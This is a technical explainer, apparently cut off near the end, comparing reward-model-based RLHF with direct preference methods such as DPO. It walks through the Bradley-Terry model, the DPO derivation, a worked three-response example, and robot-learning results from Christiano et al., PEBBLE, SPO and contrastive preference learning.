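# When learning a reward model first beats learning a policy directly from preferences

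## Two ways to learn a policy from preferences

Preference learning trains a machine on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. It suits tasks like scrambling an egg or giving a helpful answer, where nobody can define success in terms a computer can measure, but most people can pick the better of two attempts. The training changes a policy, which is a rule, nowadays a neural network, that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. A robot's policy maps sensor readings to motor commands. A language model is also a policy, since it maps a prompt to a response, one word-piece (or token) at a time.

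A two-stage method first uses preference comparisons to fit a reward model, a separate network that gives any behaviour a numerical score, and then looks for a policy whose behaviour scores highly. A direct method skips the separate network and trains the policy on the comparisons with a supervised loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known direct method, DPO, and reported that it matched or beat a two-stage system at controlling sentiment, summarizing forum posts and answering single questions. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two-stage method had a higher average score on each of the five preference datasets tested. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the systems differed in many ways besides the reward model.

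### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

In robot control, people usually compare segments, which are short sequences of the robot's observations and actions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. The contractor could pick either clip, call them equally good, or decline to compare them. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded the declined pairs. Most answers took three to five seconds.

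With text, people compare whole responses to one prompt. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper behind the InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked labellers to rank four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Responses to one prompt start from the same point, whereas two robot segments generally begin in different states, and a person may favour a clip partly because the robot happened to be upright when it began.

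To turn such choices into numbers, nearly everyone in this field uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

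Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. A robot segment's score is the sum of the rewards for its steps. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predictions. The absolute level of the reward therefore cannot be determined from comparisons, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. In practice, researchers fix the level by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, shifted their scores so that responses written by their labellers averaged zero.

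The Bradley-Terry model is an idealization. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and under Bradley-Terry all such disagreement must come from small gaps in score. Christiano and colleagues did not fully accept this, so they assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however wide the gap. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, raise the deeper problem that people's preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no set of scores can reproduce. But DPO and the standard two-stage method both assume Bradley-Terry, so its failures do not by themselves favour either one.

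### The two-stage method

The starting material is a dataset $D$ of triples: a prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$. The first stage fits a reward model $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, by choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable under Bradley-Terry. That amounts to minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

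The loss for a pair with equal scores is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. It falls towards zero as the preferred response's score rises above the other's, and grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the model scores the rejected response higher. This is logistic regression on the difference in scores. In language work, the reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for every policy size, including 175 billion, partly because training larger reward models could be unstable.

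Once trained, the network can score any response, including ones unlike any that people have compared. Much of the argument over two-stage methods is about how accurate its scores are for those unfamiliar responses.

The second stage looks for a policy $\pi$ with high scores that stays near a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the policy as it stood before preference training:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

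The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that $\pi$ generates, and it equals zero only when the two policies agree. The weight $\beta$ controls how strongly $\pi$ is penalized for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the single response with the highest score, which may be high only because of an error in the reward model. Researchers call it over-optimization when raising the learned score further makes true performance worse. The penalty keeps the policy mostly to responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

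Solving this problem for a language model takes some work, because generating discrete tokens breaks the chain of derivatives from the score back to the policy's parameters. The usual tool is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO runs in a loop:

1. The current policy generates a batch of behaviour: responses to prompts, or movements of a robot.
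2. The reward model scores the batch. In language work the system also subtracts the KL penalty, token by token.
3. A further network, the value function, estimates the score to expect in each situation. The amount by which an action beats that estimate is its advantage.
4. Several passes of gradient steps make actions with positive advantage more probable and the others less so. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push the ratio of new to old probability outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2.
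5. The system throws the batch away and samples a new one from the updated policy.

Schulman and colleagues designed the clipping so that one batch could safely be used for several updates. The first step of the loop matters for the comparison with direct methods. Throughout training, PPO generates and learns from on-policy data, meaning behaviour from the current version of the policy, and the reward model scores all of it.

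The second stage can also use methods other than PPO. Christiano and colleagues trained their simulated robots with an older, related algorithm and collected new human comparisons as the robots improved. A cruder option is best-of-N sampling, in which the system samples N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. Because this leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, it is useful for testing a reward model separately from reinforcement learning, but it takes a lot of compute each time it is used.

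### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO starts from the same objective and solves it with pencil and paper. The derivation below follows Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on post-training. Fix a prompt $x$, change the sign of the objective and divide by $\beta$. Maximizing penalized reward then becomes

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log w(y)\big],\qquad w(y)=e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

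This looks like a KL divergence between $\pi$ and $w$, which is the reference policy with each response weighted up or down according to its reward. But $w$ falls short in one respect: summed over all responses it does not come to 1. Dividing by the sum repairs that. The sum is called the partition function,

$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and it depends on the prompt and the reward but not on $\pi$. The objective is now a true KL divergence minus the constant $\log Z(x)$. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

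$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

As a recipe this is of little use, since $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response and nobody can compute it for a language model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term is the same for every response to a given prompt, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards. In the subtraction $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a preference probability that contains two policies and no reward model. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, and write $s_\theta(x,y)$ for the value of $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at response $y$ to prompt $x$. Asking again for the parameters that make the recorded choices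 most probable then yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

This loss is the reward-model loss with $s_\theta$ in place of $r_\phi$. The implicit reward $s_\theta$ is a score computed from the probabilities that the policy and its reference assign to a response. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

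In principle, the change of variables loses nothing. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that for any reward function there is a policy whose implicit reward differs from it only by an amount that depends on the prompt. That difference changes neither the preferences nor the best policy, though the amount cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt. Theorems about when the two routes must end at the same policy build on this result and add further conditions. Contrastive preference learning (CPL), a direct method for segments of robot behavior, makes a different assumption about what people compare.

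In practice, PPO computes the KL penalty throughout training on responses the policy has just generated, whereas DPO generates no responses and compares the policy with the reference policy only on the pairs in the dataset. Raheja and Pochhi say that the KL constraint holds at the optimum of DPO's derivation but does not restrain the policy during training.

### Three responses, one comparison

A small example shows where the two methods can differ. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. People prefer A to B 80% of the time. Nobody has compared C with A or B. The KL weight $\beta$ is 1.

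Under Bradley-Terry, the reward gap between A and B is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(0.8/0.2)=\ln 4$, or about 1.39. We can set B's reward to 0 and A's to $\ln 4$. The reward-model loss does not contain C, so C's reward is whatever the network outputs. If it outputs 0.5, the formula for the best policy multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the corresponding reward, which gives $0.5\times 4=2$ for A, $0.3\times 1=0.3$ for B and $0.2\times e^{0.5}\approx 0.33$ for C. Dividing by their sum, 2.63, gives probabilities of about 0.76, 0.11 and 0.13.

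The DPO loss reaches its minimum when the difference in implicit reward between A and B is also $\ln 4$, that is, when

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=4\times\frac{0.5}{0.3}\approx 6.67.$$

This is the only condition, and many policies meet it, including the two-stage policy above. In the table, every policy except the reference has the same ratio of A to B before rounding, and the same DPO loss.

| Policy | A | B | C |
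|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Two-stage, reward model scores C at −2 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Two-stage, reward model scores C at 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Two-stage, reward model scores C at 2 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| DPO, C happens to keep its reference share | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| DPO, C happens to end at 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The two-stage method's score for C can be wrong, because the reward model generalizes it from the comparison of A with B (and, in a real system, from comparisons on other prompts). If people would actually put C two points below B, the correct policy would give C about 1%, but a reward model that outputs 0.5 for C raises this to 13%. Still, the two-stage method has a definite score for C and an objective that uses it, whereas under DPO, C's probability depends on how the policy network happens to change while it learns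 about A and B.

How much this matters depends on the networks. The simplest possible policy is a table of three adjustable numbers, the unnormalized log-probabilities of A, B and C. When this policy is trained with DPO from the reference, each gradient step raises A's number by as much as it lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged, and training ends at probabilities of about 0.74, 0.11 and 0.15. A reward model that is also a table of three numbers, all starting at zero, ends with A at $\ln 2$, B at $-\ln 2$ and C still at 0. The best policy for those rewards is again 0.74, 0.11 and 0.15. With no generalization in either the policy or the reward model, the two methods give exactly the same result. A real network shares its parameters across responses, so learning about A and B also shifts C, and a reward model and a policy may shift it in different directions.

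Several papers explain precisely what the DPO loss leaves undetermined. *C2-DPO* (2025) points out that the loss gives only one equation for two unknowns, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, so both can fall towards zero together without raising the loss. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that when each pair has only one or a few labels, as is common, the optimal solutions include policies that place nearly all probability on responses absent from the data. A larger $\beta$ slows the drift towards such a policy but doesn't change where it ends. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) traces the problem to a simplification of the term that should keep the policy near its reference. Restoring the full term constrains the probabilities of responses that nobody compared, but computing it exactly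 would require going through every possible response, so the method approximates it.

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue against DPO with their own three-response example. Their reference policy gives the third response zero probability. DPO can still give it a probability of 0.9, while the KL-penalized optimum must leave it at zero. They conclude that the policies a two-stage method can reach are a proper subset of those that minimize the DPO loss. This argument depends heavily on the zero probability. A language model ordinarily gives every response some probability, however small, and once C has a positive reference share, any share for C strictly between 0 and 1 is the two-stage optimum for some score of C. The two-stage method would produce the 0.90 in the last row of the table if its reward model scored C at about 4.6.

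Xu and colleagues' small experiment is more informative than the counterexample. With eight prompts, eight responses and few comparisons, both DPO and the learned reward model overrated some responses outside the data. DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO used a reward model with similar errors but kept these responses at low probability, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty on freshly generated samples. If they are right, better reward scores contributed almost nothing to PPO's advantage in this experiment.

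### What else a comparison may change

A comparison of a two-stage system with a direct one may therefore vary several things at once: the explicit reward model, on-policy data, unlabelled data that is later given labels, the optimizer, the amount of tuning and the source of the labels. A better result for the two-stage system is evidence for the reward model only to the extent that the experiment held the other five constant or measured their effects.

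An explicit reward model can add something the policy lacks, because it can be a different size and train on different data. Ivison and colleagues, for example, trained a 13-billion-parameter policy against reward models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. DPO's implicit reward comes from the policy network, so its size and training data can't be chosen separately.

The effect of on-policy data is the hardest to separate from the reward model's, because PPO cannot run without on-policy data. In a comparison that was careful by the field's standards, Ivison and colleagues gave DPO and PPO the same labelled pairs, but they note that PPO also trained on responses from its own policy. Those extra responses could explain part of any difference between the two methods.

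Relabelling means using a learned model to attach rewards or preferences to behaviour that no person has judged, so a system can learn from far more material than people have compared. Ouyang and colleagues ran PPO on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Christiano and colleagues trained robots and game players with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment, and the reward model scored the rest. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarization test, PPO also had extra unlabelled forum posts that DPO did not use. A direct method could in principle learn from the same posts if responses to them were labelled.

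The choice of optimizer alone can change results substantially. Schulman and colleagues tested versions of their algorithm on seven simulated robot tasks, using the true reward rather than a learned reward model. They scaled the scores so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run scored 1. The version with clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The version with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, lowered by one task on which training left the robot worse than random.

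Tuning is less visible and can favour either side. For the sentiment task, Rafailov and colleagues changed their PPO code to normalize rewards, tuned its settings further, and tried a range of penalties for each method. For dialogue, they used an existing PPO model from another source. They found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat an untuned base model, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO. They also say they barely tuned DPO's $\beta$ for summarization. Xu and colleagues later found that PPO performed best only with large batches, normalized advantages and a reference model that slowly follows the policy. A PPO baseline without these may lose to DPO for reasons unrelated to reward models.

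Preference labels can come from people, programs or other language models. Christiano and colleagues ran many of their tests with a synthetic judge that always picked the segment with the higher true reward. Its labels contain no mistakes and fit a reward function by construction, so they are easier for a reward model to learn from than people's labels. With labels from a language model, the risk is that the preference step may mostly make up for weak demonstrations. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* studied systems that learn first from one model's demonstrations and then from another model's preferences. It attributed nearly all the improvement from the preference step to the practice of using a weaker model for the demonstrations than for the judging.

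The source of labels matters most when a direct method is trained online, because every new pair of responses must be judged. DPO in its original form trains offline on a fixed dataset, but its loss does not require this. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024) has the current policy write two responses to each prompt, uses another language model to pick the better one, and applies a direct loss to the pair before sampling again. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives the prohibitive cost of human labels as the reason for using a model as the judge. Other methods use the policy's own implicit reward to pick the better response, according to the review of online DPO in *SAIL* (2026). Xu and colleagues combined a direct loss with an explicit reward model, using the reward model to label new pairs for repeated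 rounds of DPO.

"Direct" thus describes the loss, while "offline" describes the data. A method that learns a reward model can also be offline. For example, a robot can learn a policy by fitting a reward model, using it to score a fixed log of old behaviour, and training on that log, all without making any new movements.

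## Online robot learning with a reward model: Christiano et al. and PEBBLE

In robot control, the two-stage method often runs online. The robot keeps generating new behaviour, a person or a program keeps comparing examples of it, and the reward model and the policy change together. Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that this could work with deep neural networks, and a 2021 system called PEBBLE made better use of each comparison. Because both systems used a reward model throughout, their evidence about its value comes mostly from ablations, experiments that remove or change one component at a time.

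### The 2017 loop

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes side by side:

1. The policy moves the robot in a simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of segments from this behaviour and sends them to a person to compare.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far, and the first process switches to the new version.

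The reward model for the robots was an ensemble of three networks, each with two layers of 64 units. Each network trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, and the reward was the average of their normalized outputs. To choose which pairs to show the person, the system drew ten times as many candidates as it needed and kept the ones on which the three networks disagreed most.

A quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy at the start. The labelling rate then fell gradually, reaching half its initial value after two million time steps. This schedule was a compromise between giving the policy a decent reward model from the beginning and saving labels for states that the robot reached only later.

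The researchers tested the loop on eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, ranging from balancing a pendulum to making a four-legged "ant" run. The robots never received the true reward. In the standard versions of some of these tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling is bad. The researchers replaced this early ending with a penalty that the robot had to learn about from the comparisons.

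With 700 labels, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight tasks, though training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, it did slightly better than the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest this is because the learned reward gives credit to behaviour that usually comes before success, and so guides the robot at more steps. Human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as synthetic ones, depending on the task. The method could also teach behaviour for which nobody had written a reward function. A one-legged hopper learned repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

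The ant task was an exception. Human labels did much better than synthetic ones there, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer an ant that was standing upright. That instruction added useful information about the task, but it had nothing to do with the choice between a reward model and a direct loss. Each result with human labels also comes from a single run, whereas the other curves average five.

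### When the labels go stale

In one ablation, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of spreading them out, and performance was poor. Each run still had 700 labels from an error-free synthetic judge, and the reward networks and optimizer stayed the same.

During training, the policy moves away from the behaviour that the labels describe. Early segments show unskilled movements, and a reward model can rank all of them correctly while capturing only part of the true reward. As the policy gets better at this partial goal, it reaches states that no label covers, where the predicted reward may be badly wrong. This also happened in the video game Pong, where policies trained on early labels sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same shots.

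So an explicit reward model doesn't by itself protect a two-stage method from over-optimization. The ablation also suggests that if a two-stage system gets fresh labels throughout training and an offline direct method doesn't, the age of the labels may explain some of the difference between them. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) found much the same on other simulated control tasks, where performance consistently declined when they froze the reward model partway through training.

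Recent labels can still be poorly chosen. On some tasks, Christiano and colleagues got worse results from picking the pairs with the most disagreement than from picking pairs at random. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A comparison may improve the reward model overall but concern behaviour irrelevant to what the current policy needs to learn next. They chose queries to fit the current policy and changed how the system replays past experience to match, which reduced both the labels and the robot experience needed for learning.

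### PEBBLE: explore, label, relabel

The 2017 system wasted robot experience because its optimizer for the robots, trust region policy optimization, is on-policy like PPO and discards each batch of behaviour after learning from it. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) kept the old behaviour and continued learning from it as the reward model changed.

PEBBLE begins with a period of exploration before anyone answers a query. An untrained robot mostly twitches on the spot, and a comparison between two clips of twitching is nearly useless. During this period the robot therefore earns an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states,

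$$r_{\text{int}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{(k)}\rVert,$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of state $s$ among the states visited so far. The reward is large when the robot is far from anywhere it has been. By the time the first query arrives, the robot has produced a range of different movements to compare.

The system then collects comparisons and fits an ensemble of three reward networks with the same Bradley-Terry loss as before. To train the policy it uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, meaning one that can learn from behaviour that earlier versions of the policy generated. A replay buffer stores every transition, which consists of a state $s$, the action $a$, the next state $s'$ and a predicted reward $r$. A network called the critic learns to estimate the long-run reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Its training target is

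$$y=r+\gamma\,V(s'),$$

where $V(s')$ is the current estimate of the value of the next state and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts the future. The policy then shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly. The target needs only the transition and the current value estimate, so it doesn't matter which version of the policy chose the action, and a transition from an hour ago is still usable.

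However, the stored rewards go out of date as the reward model changes. After several updates, the buffer contains rewards from several different models, and the critic is trained to fit all of them. Christiano and colleagues avoided this kind of problem by using on-policy algorithms, which cope better with a changing reward. PEBBLE instead relabels the buffer after each update of the reward model $\hat r_\psi$, replacing every stored reward with $\hat r_\psi(s,a)$. This requires no new robot movements or preference labels.

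### How one label reaches many transitions

Relabelling lets a single comparison affect behaviour that nobody has compared. Suppose a person prefers segment $\sigma^+$ to segment $\sigma^-$, and the reward model had given that choice probability $P$. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the predicted reward of any transition $(s,a)$ by approximately

$$\Delta\hat r(s,a)\approx\eta\,(1-P)\;\nabla_\psi\hat r(s,a)\cdot\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\psi\hat r(s_t^+,a_t^+)-\sum_t\nabla_\psi\hat r(s_t^-,a_t^-)\Big].$$

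The transition $(s,a)$ doesn't have to be in either segment. Its reward goes up if the network treats it as similar to the preferred segment, and down if it is more like the rejected one.

Suppose the reward model predicts $w$ times the robot's forward speed, with $w=0$ at first. A person compares two clips of 50 steps each, with average speeds of 1.0 and 0.5, and picks the faster one. The model initially gives this choice a probability of $P=0.5$, and the summed speeds differ by 25, so one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises $w$ to $0.01\times0.5\times25=0.125$. If the buffer holds 100,000 transitions, relabelling now gives each one a reward of 0.125 times its speed, although the person saw only 100 of them.

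The critic extends the label's effect further, because it learns from the stored transitions that a certain crouch tends to lead to a fast stride. The crouch therefore gains value even though it is slow. The unlabelled data supplies information about how the robot's body works, which the preference labels don't contain. But errors spread as easily as useful information. If the faster clip also happened to show a raised leg, and the reward model had a weight for that feature, relabelling would reward raised legs throughout the buffer.

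Compare this with a plain direct loss on segments, which in its basic form is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum_{(\sigma^+,\sigma^-)}\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)-\alpha\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the scale. The outer sum runs over compared pairs only. For a transition outside those pairs, $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ doesn't appear anywhere in the loss, and the derivative with respect to it is zero. As with response C in the three-response example, the policy may still change there, but the loss is the same whether that change helps or does harm.

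In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people judged less than 1% of the behaviour. A loss that trained the policy directly on those judgements alone would have had no gradient from the rest. A direct method can use unjudged behaviour if something else labels it first. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) uses a preference predictor to do this on offline data.

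### PEBBLE's results and its ablation

Lee, Smith and Abbeel tested PEBBLE on three locomotion tasks with 400 to 1,400 labels, and on six Meta-world tasks with 2,500 to 50,000 labels. Meta-world is a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm performs tasks such as opening drawers and pressing buttons. A program with access to the true reward supplied the labels. The main baseline, Preference PPO, was a new implementation of the 2017 method with PPO as the optimizer.

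With 1,400 labels on the locomotion tasks, PEBBLE performed as well as SAC with the true reward, while Preference PPO fell short of PPO with the true reward. On every Meta-world task, PEBBLE matched SAC with the true reward and beat Preference PPO. The researchers also used human labels to teach a few new behaviours, including a backflip that a hopper learned from only 50 comparisons.

At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured, a budget of 1,400 comparisons takes between one and two hours, but 50,000 would take one person roughly 40 to 70 hours. PEBBLE's results on the harder manipulation tasks therefore depended on a program that could answer that many comparisons without error.

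PEBBLE's advantage over Preference PPO may come from its added exploration period, its use of an off-policy optimizer instead of an on-policy one, or its different way of selecting queries. Both systems learned a reward model from preferences, so we can't use the comparison to measure how much a reward model helps.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel added relabelling and exploration one at a time on a task in which a four-legged robot has to walk, using 1,400 labels. Relabelling improved performance significantly, and adding exploration made learning faster and raised the final performance further. This ablation covers only one task, but Swamy and colleagues also found in their control experiments that relabelling old transitions worked better than keeping the rewards stored with them.

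Both ablations compare up-to-date rewards with outdated ones, and a reward model supplied both. They show that a two-stage method with a replay buffer performs a good deal worse if it doesn't relabel. They can't show how well a direct method, which has no stored rewards to go out of date, would do with the same labels.

### What later systems changed

Much of the later work keeps PEBBLE's structure and tries to use fewer labels. According to *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), RUNE rewards the robot for visiting states where the reward networks disagree, and RIME filters out labels that look wrong. Among the 2025 systems, Proximal Policy Exploration sends the robot to rarely visited regions close to its current policy. Multi-Type Preference Learning trains the reward model to predict closer rewards for two segments labeled "equally good".

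*SENIOR* (2025) combines a new way of choosing queries with preference-guided exploration. On a task where a robot arm locks a door, one version succeeded nearly 100% of the time with 250 labels, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. All the methods started with PEBBLE's exploration period, so it can't explain the difference.

Other successors bring in outside knowledge through the reward model. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) starts from a rough reward function supplied by an engineer or another source, and uses preferences only to learn a correction to it. Muslimani and Taylor's *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* takes recordings of bad behaviour, assigns all of it the lowest possible reward, and trains the reward model on that before anyone gives feedback. Being able to use information other than preferences is an advantage of having a separate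 network that scores single steps. But a fair test would have to give a direct method some access to that extra information too.

### Direct methods online

Neither Christiano and colleagues nor Lee, Smith and Abbeel could compare their method with a modern direct one, since DPO appeared only in 2023. Their experiments show that an agent can learn a lot from few labels by using a reward model, but they don't test whether a direct method would have done as well with the same labels and the same fresh behaviour.

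DPO doesn't transfer to robots without changes. Its derivation treats a response as a single choice, but a robot's segment depends on many actions and on chance events in its surroundings. In 2024, *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* still described the general problem of learning from preferences without inferring a reward as open.

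Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, provide a head-to-head test against PEBBLE. Their method, PPL, is a direct method that also takes into account which policy produced each segment. This matters because a robot can end up somewhere good through a poor policy and some luck, and a loss that assumes every segment came from the best policy will draw the wrong lesson from it. PPL gives each step of a segment the score

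$$\alpha\big(\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\bar D(\pi_b\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta;s,a)\big),$$

where $\pi_b$ is the policy that generated the segment and $\bar D$ adds up the discounted KL divergence between $\pi_b$ and $\pi_\theta$ over the states that follow. The sum of these scores replaces the sum of log-probabilities in the direct loss. In practice PPL estimates $\bar D$ from the later steps of the same segment, so it still learns only from compared behaviour. An online system knows $\pi_b$ exactly, since it has just run that policy.

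On five Meta-world tasks, PPL's success rates were comparable to PEBBLE's. PPL started from scratch, without PEBBLE's exploration period, and used 8.8% as many parameters because it has neither a reward model nor a critic. This is fairly strong evidence that online robot learning doesn't require an explicit reward model. It is weaker evidence about which approach is better, because the two systems also differ in their optimizers and pretraining, and only PPL uses policy labels. PEBBLE was also four years old by then, and *SENIOR* reports much better label efficiency than PEBBLE-style baselines. Cho and colleagues add that online learning was quite sensitive to how the system sampled its queries.

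*Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2024) also uses PEBBLE as a baseline for an end-to-end online method. That method changes the optimization procedure and compares several segments at a time instead of two, so the comparison with PEBBLE doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model either.

The experiment by Swamy and colleagues comes closest to doing so. Their method, SPO, removes the learned reward model but still uses reinforcement learning, so it isn't a direct method in the sense of DPO. SPO compares each new trajectory, a complete run of the robot, with a queue of recent ones. The trajectory's reward is the share of these comparisons it wins, divided equally among its steps. The baseline learned a reward model from comparisons of trajectories in the replay buffer. The two methods differed only in the source of the reward. Both used SAC for the continuous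 control tasks, with policy and critic networks of the same size, and both could query the judge throughout training.

When the judge always preferred the trajectory with the higher true reward, SPO matched or beat the reward model. This should have been ideal for a reward model, since a reward function explained every label. When Swamy and colleagues flipped labels at random, SPO still did about as well as the reward model on some tasks but noticeably worse on others. They had expected something like this, because a reward model fits many comparisons at once and so averages out some of their errors.

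The reward-model baseline did worse than SPO when the robot had to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its reward in the last quarter of the run under a limit. SPO consistently learned to earn high reward early and less later, but the baseline often failed to. Its reward model scored each step from the state and action alone, so it could not directly represent a limit on the total reward earned in a particular part of the run.

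SPO's results depend on labels being easy to obtain, because it compares every new trajectory with all those in its queue, which usually holds between 10 and 100. A run of 1,000 trajectories would take 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons, while PEBBLE learned its locomotion tasks from 1,400 or fewer.

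## Simulated manipulation: contrastive preference learning against offline reinforcement learning

Offline, a two-stage method and a direct method can learn from the same log of old behaviour and the same comparisons, so neither has the advantage of fresh data. In the best-known experiment of this kind, from *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023), the direct method, CPL, beat a two-stage baseline on most of six simulated robot-arm tasks. In 2025 another group ran both methods on new data and got nearly the opposite result.

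### Preferences as regret

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards, and PEBBLE relies on the same assumption. In 2022, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed instead that people judge a segment by its regret, which is how much worse the behaviour was than the best available from the same states.

Suppose a robot starts five steps from a goal and earns a reward of 1 only for reaching it. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments have a total reward of zero, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will choose between them at random, though almost anyone would pick the first.

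The two segments differ in regret. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state $d$ steps from the goal is worth $0.9^d$, so the robot's starting state is worth 0.59. The first segment follows the best route and has no regret. The second leaves the robot seven steps from the goal, in a state worth 0.48, or 0.39 after discounting for the two steps it took. Its regret is $0.59 - 0.39 = 0.20$.

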